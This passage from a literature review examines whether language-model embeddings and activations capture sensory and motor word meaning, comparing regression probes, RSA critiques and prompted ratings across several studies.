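The ratings by Binder and colleagues suit this test because they cover taste and leg movement as well as pleasantness and thought, all for the same words. Akira Utsumi predicted these ratings in 2018 and 2020 from older, fixed word vectors, and reached a conclusion closer to the opposing view. According to Chersoni and colleagues, social and cognitive attributes were easier to predict than most sensory ones, and Utsumi suggested this was because the vectors came only from text.

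Chersoni and colleagues repeated the test with ten sets of vectors. Eight sets had one fixed vector per word, and the other two came from BERT and ELMo, an earlier model whose vectors also depend on context. For these two, the researchers averaged each word's output vectors over 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. They used partial least squares, a linear method, and predicted the ratings of each of 534 words with a regression fitted to the other 533.

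The rank correlation between predicted and human ratings, averaged over the attributes, was .77 for BERT, .69 for GloVe and −.01 for random vectors. A version of word2vec that learned from grammatical relations instead of neighbouring words matched BERT at .77. For 30 per cent of the words, the profile predicted from BERT was closer to the word's own human ratings than to any other word's, compared with about 0.2 per cent expected from guessing.

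As in Utsumi's work, attributes concerning thought, cause and social life were predicted best and most sensory domains less well, although taste was also among the best. Space and time were especially hard to predict. Accuracy also varied widely within domains. Colour, shape and the movement of living things were among the best-predicted visual attributes, and fast movement was much easier to predict than slow movement. These results fit poorly with any account that treats "sensory meaning" as one thing that text either has or lacks.

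Chersoni and colleagues also used their regressions to predict the attributes of verbs from a standard classification. They trained a classifier to identify cooking verbs by these predicted attributes, and it gave the most weight to taste, temperature and smell. For verbs of running, the top three were leg movement, motion and path. Nobody had rated these verbs for this purpose, but the predictions are what one would expect from a person.

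Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023), in *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese*, translated the words and questions and collected 15 sets of ratings for each word. The Chinese ratings correlated with the English ones at .59 on average across attributes. Ridge regression on fixed Chinese word vectors predicted the Chinese ratings at .49. This is well below the English results, but the Chinese ratings are probably noisier because each word had about half as many raters. The regression again predicted thought best, and it predicted sensory and motor attributes relatively well. Space, number, events and attention were hard to predict.

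This study also shows why it matters how the correlations are averaged. Researchers can correlate predictions with ratings across words, separately for each attribute, or across attributes, separately for each word. With random vectors, one of Qiu and colleagues' three regression methods scored −.02 across words but .51 across attributes. The method had learned nothing about individual words, but it could still learn that most words are rated higher for sight than for taste. Only the correlation across words shows whether the vectors contain information about the attribute.

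### Turton and colleagues' test of four language models

In *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020) compared activations from BERT with those from two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet, and from GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI. For each of the 535 words, they collected 250 random sentences, mostly from news text, and averaged the word's activations over them at every layer.

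They then trained a small neural network for each attribute and each layer of the language model. In 20-fold cross-validation, each network was trained on 95 per cent of the words at a time. The networks had three hidden layers, so they could also use information that a linear formula would miss. Good scores therefore show that the activations contain the information, but not that a linear formula would find all of it.

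Turton and colleagues suspected that some of the random sentences used a word in the wrong sense. The ratings for *arm*, for example, clearly describe a limb, not a weapon. They therefore repeated the test with ten sentences per word, hand-picked to fit the ratings. The table gives the mean *R*² over all 65 attributes at each model's best layer.

| Vectors | 250 random sentences | Ten chosen sentences |
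|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | .616 | .643 |
| XLNet Large | .670 | .714 |
| RoBERTa Large | .674 | .741 |
| BERT Large | .679 | .729 |

Numberbatch, a set of fixed vectors that also draws on a hand-built network of concepts, scored .646. Averaging context over random sentences, as Turton and colleagues did, therefore helped the models little, and GPT-2 did worse than the fixed vectors.

The *R*² varied far more between attributes than between models. The variance was .011 between attributes and .001 between models, which makes the typical spread about three times as large between attributes. With random sentences, the *R*² was about .8 for shape but only about .3 for slowness. Models with different training tended to do well or badly on the same attributes. This suggests that the cause is something the models share, such as the content of text, or the ratings themselves, which may be noisier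 for some attributes.

The gain from choosing sentences calls for some caution, because Turton and colleagues looked at a word's ratings before choosing the sentences from which a network would predict those ratings. Matching the sense was reasonable because the raters had seen a sentence that fixed it, although Turton and colleagues thought they had seen no context. Using the raters' own sentences would have avoided the problem, but Chersoni and colleagues note that Binder and colleagues did not release them with the ratings.

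The scores for single attributes with chosen sentences don't fit the idea that text leaves out the senses. For BERT Large they include:

| Attribute | *R*² | Attribute | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | .93 | Pleasant | .71 |
| Human | .90 | Arm movement | .69 |
| Shape | .86 | Happy | .68 |
| Unpleasant | .82 | Leg movement | .62 |
| Sight | .81 | Moving away | .57 |
| Smell | .78 | Slow | .47 |
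| Hearing | .76 | Dark | .39 |

Activations predicted taste and smell ratings better than pleasantness (valence) ratings, although prompted ratings matched people's best on pleasantness. This is probably partly because taste is easy to predict crudely. Foods score high and nearly everything else scores close to zero, so a network that recognises foods already explains most of the variation. Pleasantness is harder to predict this way because it varies among words of every kind.

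### The same adjective with different nouns

If activations reflect sensory experience in context, they should also change when the same word changes meaning. Turton and colleagues used an older norm of 774 property-object pairs, in which people rated the property for five senses. *Abrasive* scored 4.81 for touch when paired with *sandpaper*, but only 2.37 with *lava*.

They gave the models each pair and predicted the ratings from the activation of the property word. For BERT, the mean *R*² over the five senses was .729. When they averaged each property's activations over its two objects, so that the vector could no longer distinguish the objects, the mean fell to .607. The largest drop was for taste, from .800 to .611.

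Each property occurs in two pairs, and Turton and colleagues don't mention keeping both pairs in the same part of the data. If the pairs were split up, training a network on *abrasive lava* would have made *abrasive sandpaper* easier to predict, so the absolute scores may be too high. This would have helped the averaged activations equally, so it doesn't easily explain the advantage of the separate ones.

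### Lancaster ratings and invented words

The Binder table has only a few hundred words. Gupta and colleagues used 34,110 of the Lancaster entries to develop SENSE, a small neural network that predicts all eleven sensorimotor ratings from a word's vector. They trained it on 70 per cent of the entries and tested it on 15 per cent that they had not used for training or tuning.

With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, always guessing the average rating gave a mean squared error of 0.028. Using BERT's vectors, SENSE reduced this by 43 per cent, to 0.016. Its error was the same with word2vec and 0.017 with GloVe. A simpler method, which averaged the ratings of the five training words with the most similar vectors, did slightly better with word2vec (0.015). Words with similar vectors therefore tend to have similar sensory ratings, and predicting those ratings doesn't require BERT or a complex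 readout.

Gupta and colleagues found the smallest errors for taste and smell, and conclude that word co-occurrence captures these senses well. Squared error is a poor basis for this comparison because most words are rated close to zero for taste and smell, so even guessing zero for every word would produce small errors. Ratings for sight and hearing vary much more from word to word, which makes larger errors possible.

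Their second test used invented words, which a program generated to be pronounceable and resemble English. SENSE predicted ratings for these words and gave *crilollering* the highest possible rating for hearing. The researchers then showed 281 students seven invented words at a time and asked them to pick the three most related to a given sense or body part. Three of the seven had high predicted ratings for that sense or body part, and the other four had high predicted ratings for a different one.

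The share of students who picked a word correlated with its predicted rating as follows:

| Dimension | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Interoception | .73 |
| Hearing | .69 |
| Torso | .57 |
| Sight | .56 |
| Taste | .54 |
| Hand and arm | .43 |

The correlations for smell, touch, foot and leg, head, and mouth were not significant. Each correlation appears to be based on 28 words, so the one for hand and arm would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing eleven dimensions.

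These words refer to nothing the students could have experienced, so both they and BERT could rely only on resemblances to real words. One of the words with a high predicted rating for interoception was *caeduseousness*, and English uses *-ness* for many inner states, such as *sadness* and *dizziness*. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in groups of letters such as *tion*. For interoception, the model's predictions for these groups correlated at .63 with how often students picked words containing them. For hearing, they found no significant relation. The experiment shows that the vectors contain some of people's associations with word forms, which is different from knowing how things feel.

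### Chinese ratings and their geometry

*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* gives a clearer picture of the separate dimensions. It uses fixed word vectors instead of a large language model so that the training data would contain no images or published ratings. The result is therefore about the information in text, not directly about model activations.

The rank correlation between predicted and human ratings averaged .62 over the eleven dimensions, but ranged from .39 for taste to .78 for sight. The average is close to the correlation of .623 between two sets of human ratings, the new norms and an earlier Chinese set, on the words they share. This comparison is rough because the earlier set contains only nouns.

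Taste and smell had the lowest rank correlations but a comparatively high *R*². The paper suggests that the vectors contain little information about these senses, so ridge regression pulls all the predictions towards the mean and makes their ranking of the words less accurate. It also reports that more than 80 per cent of the words have ratings below 1.

The second point may be enough to explain the pattern. *R*² depends mainly on the few words with high ratings, and the predictions for those words were roughly right. *Breakfast*, for example, had a human taste rating of 4.5 and a predicted one of 3.0. Rank correlation also depends on the order of all the words rated near zero, and that order means little. With about 20 raters, one person answering 1 instead of 0 raises a word's rating from 0 to 0.05, which can move it past many others, and no vector could predict such differences.

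The study also compared the distances between concepts in the predicted and human ratings, and the two RDMs correlated at .540. The distances gave every dimension the same weight, but ratings for the torso, head, hands and legs correlated with one another at .66 to .87. General bodily movement therefore counted about four times as much as hearing. A method that captured general bodily movement but not the differences between body parts could still do fairly well.

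### Text compared with photographs

If text leaves out sensory meaning, models that learn from images should be clearly better than text-based language models at predicting how things look. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) compared the two in *Seeing What Tastes Good*. They averaged an image model's vectors for each object across several photographs, and a language model's vectors across ten sentences containing the object's name. They then fitted linear probes to both sets of averages.

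The researchers used two sets of human-derived attributes. The first was the Binder ratings for the 155 words that also had photographs. The second started from the McRae norms, for which people had listed properties of objects, such as "has 4 legs" or "tastes sweet". Such lists have gaps because people may mention teeth for a tiger but forget them for a cat, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each of 278 properties applied to each of 1,854 objects. This raised the number of objects marked as tasting good from 28 to 335.

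The table shows the typical error for the Binder ratings on the scale from 0 to 6, so lower is better. For the McRae properties, it shows a score for correct yes-or-no predictions minus the chance level, so higher is better.

| Model | Learned from | Binder error | McRae score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | text | 0.67 | 49.8 |
| DeBERTa v3 | text | 0.68 | 45.5 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 0.71 | 50.1 |
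| Swin-V2 | images without captions | 0.74 | 47.0 |
| GloVe | text | 0.89 | 39.1 |
| SigLIP before training | nothing | 1.43 | 15.4 |

Gemma and DeBERTa, which learned only from text, had the smallest errors on the Binder ratings, and Gemma nearly matched the best image model on the McRae properties. So a lack of images did not hurt the better text models much overall. But GPT-4o supplied most of the McRae answers, so the McRae column partly measures agreement with GPT-4o. The Binder regression used only 155 words, which is few for so many coordinates, so small differences in the Binder column are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

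For "tastes sweet", Gemma scored 71.8 and Swin-V2, a vision model trained without text, scored 72.9. Both probably succeeded by recognising foods. Oneata and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it by checking how far the objects with each property belong to a single category, such as food or animals. Probes scored better on properties whose objects were more concentrated in one category, with correlations of .54 for Gemma and .55 for Swin-V2. For "is dangerous", which cuts across categories, Gemma scored 51.0 and Swin-V2 only 38.7.

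For most models, anger was the easiest Binder attribute to predict and sound was the hardest. This ranking is again based on raw errors, and the 155 words all name physical objects. Few objects make people think of anger, so nearly all the anger ratings are low and easy to guess. The ranking can't be compared with that of Turton and colleagues, who used *R*² and the whole table.

### Single units that match a sense

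All of these probes combine many coordinates of a vector, but a single coordinate might also track the ratings for one dimension, such as smell. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for such coordinates, which they call units, in 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used 13,372 words with ratings for the six Lancaster senses and for valence, arousal and dominance. For each dimension, they found the unit that correlated most strongly with the ratings on 60 per cent of the words, then measured its correlation on held-out words.

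With thousands of units to choose from, one of them will usually correlate with any rating to some extent. The researchers therefore compared the units with those of a randomly rotated copy of the same vectors. A rotation leaves all distances between words unchanged, so RSA with Euclidean distance gives the same result before and after, but it mixes the coordinates. In the imaginary four-word model from earlier, the first number equals the evaluation rating. If one rotates the first two numbers by 45 degrees, they become

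(*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2,

and the best correlation of any single number with evaluation falls from 1 to 0.79. If the original coordinates were arbitrary, a random rotation would make no difference on average.

The average correlation with human ratings was slightly higher for the original units than for rotated ones, by .054 on the six senses and .032 on valence, arousal and dominance. The original units did better in 11 of the 12 models for the senses and in nine for the other three dimensions. Ridge regressions also put more of their weight on a few units in the original vectors than in rotated ones.

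de Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation whose axes matched the ratings best. On held-out words, the average correlation was about .60 for the senses and also about .60 for valence, arousal and dominance. This far exceeded the original units. The models therefore have no "smell unit" that would do the work of a regression, although their units are not completely arbitrary either.

The two figures of .60 matter more to the dispute about sensory meaning than the single units do. Each axis of the rotated space is a weighted sum of the original coordinates, so this is a linear readout, and it recovered the senses about as well as emotional meaning. One sense could still have been recovered less well than the others, since the study doesn't report them separately.

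### Dimensions recovered well and badly

The other studies allow a comparison by dimension, though they use different scores. The row for Turton and colleagues refers to BERT Large with chosen sentences.

| Study | Score | Recovered well | Recovered badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chersoni and colleagues | rank correlation | thought, cause, social life, taste | space, time, slowness |
| Turton and colleagues | *R*² | taste, human, shape, movement of living things | darkness, slowness, moving away |
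| Qiu and colleagues | rank correlation | thought; to a lesser extent senses and movement | space, number, events, attention |
| Gupta and colleagues, real words | squared error | taste, smell | sight, hearing |
| Gupta and colleagues, invented words | correlation with students' choices | interoception, hearing | smell, touch, leg, head, mouth |
| *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms* | rank correlation | sight, hearing | taste, smell |
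| Oneata and colleagues, Binder ratings | typical error | anger, face, body | sound, loudness, pleasantness |

Taste is near the top in three of these rows and at the bottom in another, and the choice of score probably explains most of the difference. The vectors separate foods from other things very well, which is enough for a high *R*² or a small error on a scale where most words are near zero. It is less clear whether they also capture how strongly different foods taste, and none of these studies tested this on foods alone.

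The studies agree more about other dimensions. In both English and Chinese, regressions predict attributes of thought well but have trouble with space and time. The models' lack of a body is a poor explanation for this pattern, because judging how long a meeting lasts doesn't obviously require a body more than judging how a lemon tastes. Regressions also do well on sight, the sense people write about most, whenever the score accounts for how much the ratings vary.

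The results for movement are the closest to those of Xu and colleagues. In Turton and colleagues' test, leg and arm movement both scored below the average for all attributes, just as motor scales had some of the lowest scores among prompted ratings. But the *R*² for leg movement was still .62, and movement was among the higher-scoring domains in the Chinese version of the Binder ratings.

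## The view that a good match does not show what a model represents

Regressions on a model's activations can predict how strongly people associate a word with taste or leg movement. Critics argue that this does not show that the model represents taste or leg movement. They have shown that a regression can also score well on meaningless ratings, and that two systems can get a high RSA score when they share only their most prominent dimension.

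### Predicting a nonsense table

In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) began with a standard test. They took BERT's token embeddings for 534 words rated by Binder and colleagues and used partial least squares with 20 components to predict 62 of the attributes. In ten-fold cross-validation, the predictions correlated with the human ratings at .74. A small neural network did about as well, at .71.

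They then replaced every rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the attribute. *Lemon* has five letters and *temperature* has eleven, so the new "temperature rating" of *lemon* was 6. The same method predicted these numbers at .71, almost as well as it had predicted the real ratings. (The paper's text gives .73, but in its table .73 is the score for predicting the nonsense numbers from themselves.)

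Two more results give a floor and a ceiling for the .74. Shuffled ratings still scored .30, and the human ratings scored only .90 when predicted from themselves. This ceiling comes from the method, because partial least squares had to reduce 62 attributes to 20 components and lost the information that didn't fit. A table of random numbers, in which no attribute helps to predict another, scored .52 when predicted from itself. That is close to √(20/62), or .57, the score expected if 20 of 62 equally important dimensions were kept.

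The ceiling is much lower for lists of properties, such as the McRae norms. Here the regression names the ten most likely properties of each concept, and the score is

F1 = 2*h* / (10 + *m*),

where *h* is the number of correct guesses and *m* is the number of properties that people listed. BERT's embeddings scored .25, which means that about three guesses in ten were correct. This looks poor, but predicting the norms from themselves scored only .27. One reason is that 67 per cent of the properties belong to a single concept, so a regression can't learn them when that concept is held out. Random properties, with the same number per concept as in the real lists, scored .10.

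Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't show that the embeddings contain the rated information, and that comparing scores between norms doesn't show which norm a model captures better. The second conclusion is hard to dispute, since a score of .25 that is close to its ceiling may reflect more shared information than a score of .74 that isn't. Whether the first conclusion holds depends on how they calculated the correlations.

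### Correlations within words and across words

A regression that has learned only each attribute's average can score well when the correlation is calculated across attributes within a word, as Qiu and colleagues' random vectors did, but not when it is calculated across words. *Prediction is not Explanation* doesn't state which direction it uses, but it describes the correlation as a way to compare rankings of features and gives "so many features on equal ranks" as the reason for the nonsense result. Both imply that the researchers ranked the 62 attributes within each word.

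The nonsense numbers are easy to predict in that direction, as four words and five attributes show:

| Word | taste | motion | duration | temperature | communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| army | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| lemon | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| kitten | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

*Communication* is a long word and most of the rated words are short, so it gets a high number for nearly every word. A regression that ignored its input could predict the averages in the bottom row for every word. This would rank the attributes perfectly for *cat*, *army* and *lemon* and almost perfectly for *kitten*, with a mean rank correlation of .975. But it would predict the same number for all four words in each column, so it couldn't rank the words at all. Longer words fit the averages less well (for *orchestra*, the smallest difference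 is with *duration*, not *taste*), which may be why the actual score was .71 rather than close to 1.

Real ratings have the same weakness. When Chersoni and colleagues calculated the correlation within each word instead of across words, it rose from .77 to .82 for BERT and from −.01 to .20 for random vectors. Attribute averages could also explain the .30 for shuffled ratings, if the shuffling left those averages unchanged.

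The nonsense table is therefore strong evidence against scores calculated within words, but not against most of the results on sensory meaning. Turton and colleagues' *R*² for taste and the correlations in the Chinese sensorimotor study compare words on one attribute at a time, so attribute averages can't raise them.

Even across words, the nonsense score would probably not fall to zero. Every number in that table depends on the length of the word, and BERT's embeddings probably carry some information about length, because long words tend to be rare and the tokenizer splits many of them. If a regression used this information to predict the numbers, its score would reflect something that is in the embeddings, even though word length has nothing to do with meaning.

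Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, repeat these results and draw the stronger conclusion that high scores come from artefacts of the method and the structure of the data, not from semantic knowledge. In their own figures, the shuffled scores are less than half the real ones on all three norms they tested, although they describe the two as nearly equal.

They also object that each layer mixes in information from other tokens, so by the middle layers the vector at a word's position no longer points in nearly the same direction as the word's embedding. A probe on the activation of *garlic* in a sentence about cooking may therefore be using information from *aroma* or *fry*. Its prediction could still be correct, but it would be based on the sentence as well as the word.

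A correct prediction also doesn't show that a model learned the information in training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* reports that a linear readout could recover a simple property of the input from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The property was already in the input, and the random weights had not destroyed it. Probing an untrained copy of the same model shows how much of a score comes from the input alone.

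### Neighbours and categories

Herasimchyk and colleagues also used a test that separates the real ratings from the nonsense. For each held-out word, they found the ten words closest to its predicted profile and counted how many were also among the ten closest to its true profile. Each test set contained about 53 words, so ten words chosen at random would include, on average, about 10/53 (.19) of the ten closest to the true profile.

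| Ratings | Predicted from BERT | Predicted from themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Human | .56 | .92 |
| Differences in word length | .30 | .95 |
| Shuffled | .19 | .47 |
| Random numbers | .19 | .45 |

The human ratings now score well above the nonsense table, and the shuffled ratings score at chance. The test works better because each attribute's average is the same for every word, so it doesn't help find a particular word's neighbours. The nonsense table still scores above chance, probably because words of equal length have identical rows in it and the embeddings partly reflect word length.

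Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings and the human ratings share information about which words are similar, but not about individual properties. They argue that two words can be equally close in two spaces for completely different reasons.

Suppose people rate whether a *horse*, *oak*, *sofa* and *spoon* are alive, and a model represents only whether each is usually outdoors. *Horse* and *oak* get 1 on both properties, and *sofa* and *spoon* get 0, so the two RDMs are identical and RSA gives a perfect 1. A regression would also predict the life ratings perfectly from the model's values. Adding *boulder*, which is outdoors but not alive, and *goldfish*, which is alive but usually indoors, lowers the RSA correlation to −.11. No statistical method could distinguish the two properties using only the first four words, because both properties have the same value for each word.

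Real word lists have this problem because things of one kind share many properties. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested its effect on the McRae norms by giving each concept random category labels. *Raven*, for example, might lose the labels "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" and gain "fruit", "building" and "musical instrument", while keeping its other properties. The score fell only from .25 to .23. They find this surprising, because word vectors are known to reflect categories well. But feathers and wings still mark a raven as a bird, so the regression could probably still predict its remaining properties from those of other birds.

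Categories can inflate RSA scores in the same way. Given a list of ten foods and ten vehicles, two systems might both place any two items from the same category closer together than any food and vehicle, but have otherwise unrelated distances. The list has 90 pairs within categories and 100 between them, so the shared category split alone gives an expected Spearman correlation of about .75.

A high score in representational similarity analysis (RSA) is evidence that two systems separate many of the same words, but it does not show that they use the same dimensions to do so. To show that both use a particular dimension, such as smell, researchers need to compare words that differ in smell but not in category, or test for smell directly.

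### When one dimension dominates the distances

RSA can also give a misleading result when both systems have the dimensions in question. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that networks represent some properties much more strongly than others, even when they compute all of them equally well.

The main example is a small network that answers two yes-or-no questions about a list of zeros and ones. The easy question is whether one particular number in the list is 1, and the hard question is whether the sum of four other numbers is odd. After training, the network answers both questions perfectly, even for new lists. In the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy question accounts for over 50 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the answer to the hard question accounts for only about 5 per cent.

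Four words are enough to reproduce the effect on RSA. Suppose system A places *hero* and *kitten* 3 units from *tyrant* and *coward* on a good–bad dimension, and *hero* and *tyrant* 1 unit from *kitten* and *coward* on a strong–weak dimension. System B has only the good–bad dimension, and system C has only the strong–weak one.

| Pairs that differ in | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in C |
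|---|---|---|---|
| strength only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| goodness only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| both | 3.16 | 3 | 1 |

Each row stands for two pairs of words. The Spearman correlation between the RDMs is .87 for A and B but 0 for A and C, even though A contains everything in C. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. A network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy task, and very different from one that had learned only the hard task.

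Difficulty matters partly because networks learn easy properties first, and what they learn first tends to account for more of the variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, training a network on the hard task first narrowed the gap between easy and hard properties but didn't close it. Properties present in 10 per cent of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, although the network had learned both perfectly. If language models behave similarly, smell may contribute little to the distances between words simply because it is relevant to so few of them.

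The number of possible answers also had an effect. The study trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to answer questions about artificial English sentences. Whether a sentence was positive, neutral or negative (three possible answers) accounted for more variance than whether it was in the past or present tense (two). These biases are common but not universal. For example, one kind of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

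In comparisons with human ratings, the concern is greatest for evaluation (how good or bad a word's meaning is), which could produce much of a match by itself. If a model separates strong words from weak ones reliably but by a small distance, that separation adds almost nothing to the measured match.

A noise ceiling doesn't remove the problem. Networks trained on hard tasks can look less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier ones. If the similarity among the hard-task networks were used as the ceiling, a network that couldn't do the hard tasks would exceed it. People might also solve the same problem in different ways, and the ceiling would count those differences as noise.

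Changing the distance measure is not an easy fix either, since cosine similarity produced similar biases. Giving every direction in the activations equal weight would mainly amplify noise, because most directions in the small network have no effect on its two answers. A regression probe has an advantage because it fits its own weights, but researchers have to choose in advance which property to look for.

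Lampinen and colleagues think the comparisons still have some value despite these problems. The network trained on both tasks resembles the easy-task network because the two compute partly the same thing. Likewise, if a match between a model and people depends entirely on the good–bad dimension, the two do agree on that dimension. The match is misleading when researchers take it as evidence about the whole structure.

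### One function, different distances

A low RSA score can also mislead. Networks trained on the same hard task can look very different, partly because there are several ways to compute a hard property. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) points this out for the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One network might have one unit for "at least one is true" and another unit for "both are true", and subtract the second from the first. A different network might have one unit for "only the first is true" and another for "only the second is true", and add them.

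| Inputs | Units in the first network | Units in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| neither true | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| only the first | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| only the second | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| both true | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two networks always give the same answer. But in the first network the two middle rows are identical and the top and bottom rows are furthest apart, while in the second the top and bottom rows are identical and the two middle rows are furthest apart. The other four distances are 1 in both networks, so the Spearman correlation between the RDMs is −1, the lowest possible.

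Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that this can happen even when two networks use the same method. Their simplest case has inputs on a circle, such as compass directions, and four units spaced 90 degrees apart. Each unit responds most strongly to its own preferred direction, and its response is

*h* = max(0, cos(θ − θ*ᵢ*)),

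where θ is the input direction and θ*ᵢ* is the unit's preferred direction. If the units prefer north, east, south and west, each of these four directions activates exactly one unit. All six distances between the four directions are then equal, so north is as far from east as from south. If one turns all the preferred directions by 45 degrees, north activates two units at .71 each and shares one of them with east. North and east are now 1 apart, and north and south are still 1.41 apart.

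Either set of units is enough to recover the direction exactly, and the geometry of a circle gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The similarity between neighbouring directions, measured as the dot product of their activations, is sin φ cos φ, where φ is the angle by which the units have been turned. This similarity ranges from 0 to 0.5 depending on φ, even though the choice of φ does not affect what the network can do.

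The effect shrinks quickly with more units of the same width. When the number of units *n* is a multiple of four, the similarity varies by (2/*n*) tan(π/*n*), which is .50 for four units and .10 for eight. But training can bring the effect back. In some networks with 15 units, the units gradually lined up in just four directions, and in others a penalty on activity left only four units active.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The more two networks differed in the angle of their units, the less similar they looked on a measure closely related to RSA (*r* = −.91). The angle had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the images (*r* = .03).

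This result makes a low RSA score weaker evidence that two systems differ in what they can do. It doesn't explain away a high score, and it applies only where the inputs have a symmetry that the task respects, which is rare for word meanings. The months form a circle, for example, but people write different things about January and July, so it is useful for a language model to treat them differently. For word ratings, the more serious error is the opposite one, in which very different systems look alike because of the structure of the test items, as with the foods and vehicles above. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth cite other work on this error.

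Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, as an extreme example of computation without readable representations. A computer can carry out every step correctly although its intermediate results look meaningless to anyone without the key. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and trained networks seem to favour simpler formats. But the example shows that, in principle, a system can have information that a probe fails to find.

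### Controls and interventions

Researchers have several replies to these criticisms, each addressing a different error. Testing on held-out words detects memorisation. On the McRae norms, Herasimchyk and colleagues increased the number of components from 25 to 300, and the score on the training words rose from .33 to .79 while the score on new words fell from .25 to .24. They therefore think many earlier studies used too many components. Held-out words do not guard against attribute averages, though, since the regression predicted the nonsense table for words it had not seen.

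Scoring each attribute across words solves that problem. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* calculated the correlations for all eleven dimensions this way, and every one was significant in a test with 1,000 random permutations. The vectors must therefore contain something related to each dimension, but it could be something other than the dimension itself, such as whether the word names a food.

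A probe might predict smell ratings only by separating foods from other things. Comparing its results with those on shuffled ratings doesn't rule this out, because an ordinary shuffle also breaks the link between ratings and categories. A stricter control would shuffle the ratings separately within foods and within other things. Foods would still have higher ratings on average, so a probe would have to predict differences within each group to do better on the real ratings. Testing a probe only on foods would serve a similar purpose, as long as there are enough foods with different ratings.

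None of these controls shows that a model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* reports this test on the small network with an easy and a hard task. The researchers subtracted the typical activations for "no" from those for "yes" on one task, then shifted the network's activations by adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference. Shifting them along the easy task's direction reversed all the easy answers and none of the hard ones. Shifting them along the hard task's direction did the opposite, unless the shift was extremely large.

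The hard answers also needed a much smaller shift, because the network represents the hard property with less variance. A property that contributes almost nothing to the distances can therefore control half of a network's answers. The closest equivalent for word ratings is the steering experiments by Kozlowski and colleagues, which provide evidence that the semantic axes have a causal role. Correlations alone could not show this.

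Interventions also have limits. Researchers can shift activations only along directions they have found, usually with a regression or a principal component analysis, so they may never test a direction that these methods miss. A strong shift may also override other parts of the model that normally contribute to the answer. If shifting the activation for *tyrant* far enough towards "good" makes a model describe a tyrant as kind, this shows that the good–bad direction can determine the answer, but the model may usually rely on something else as well.

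## Whether a model's stated ratings and its activations agree

The best-known evidence that language models lack sensory and motor meaning comes from prompted ratings, the numbers a model writes when asked the same question as human raters. Much of the evidence against this view comes from activations. Xu and colleagues found that most models' ratings of smell and leg movement matched human ratings poorly, while regressions on other models' activations predicted both fairly well. These results conflict only if a model's answers reflect all the information in its activations.

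A model's stated ratings may not show how it represents a word. People rate *lemon* 4.45 out of 5 for taste. According to *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, GPT-4o rated it 4.49, but Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, rated it 0.01. Gemma-2-9B has presumably been trained on thousands of recipes and descriptions of sour fruit, so it more likely failed at the rating task than at representing lemons.

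### Gaps between answers and activations

To rate a word, a model has to interpret the question, use the relevant information about the word and convert it into a number on the scale. A regression probe skips most of these steps because the researcher has already fitted it to human ratings on that scale.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) found a similar problem in tests of linguistic knowledge. Models' answers to questions about language were generally a worse measure of that knowledge than the probabilities the models assigned to text. Hu and Levy therefore argue that a model that fails such a question may still have the knowledge. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) reports that larger models answer such questions better.

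The gap between a model's answers and its activations depends on the task. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) tested whether models could identify passages with parallel rhetorical structure, using a score that is 1 when every correct passage ranks above every wrong one. A probe of Llama 3.2 1B's activations scored 0.93, but the model scored only 0.18 when prompted. GPT-5.2 scored 0.90 from prompts alone, so the question was answerable. But for stories with analogous plots, open models scored about 0.35 whether probed or prompted.

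Models also seem to encode facts that their outputs don't reflect. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured how often a model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, using either its output probabilities or its internal computations. The internal ranking was better by an average of 40 per cent in relative terms.

Some of this advantage may come from the probe's training. A probe for smell learns from hundreds or thousands of human ratings, while a prompted model usually gets none. A fairer comparison would give both the same examples. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) tried this with a text model predicting how strongly speakers stress each word. With 500 examples in the prompt, the model was right 62.0 per cent of the time, no better than guessing each word's most common level of stress. Examples in a prompt may therefore be a poor substitute for fitted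 weights. Fine-tuning is a closer equivalent to training a probe because it changes the model's weights.

### Forced choices and free associations

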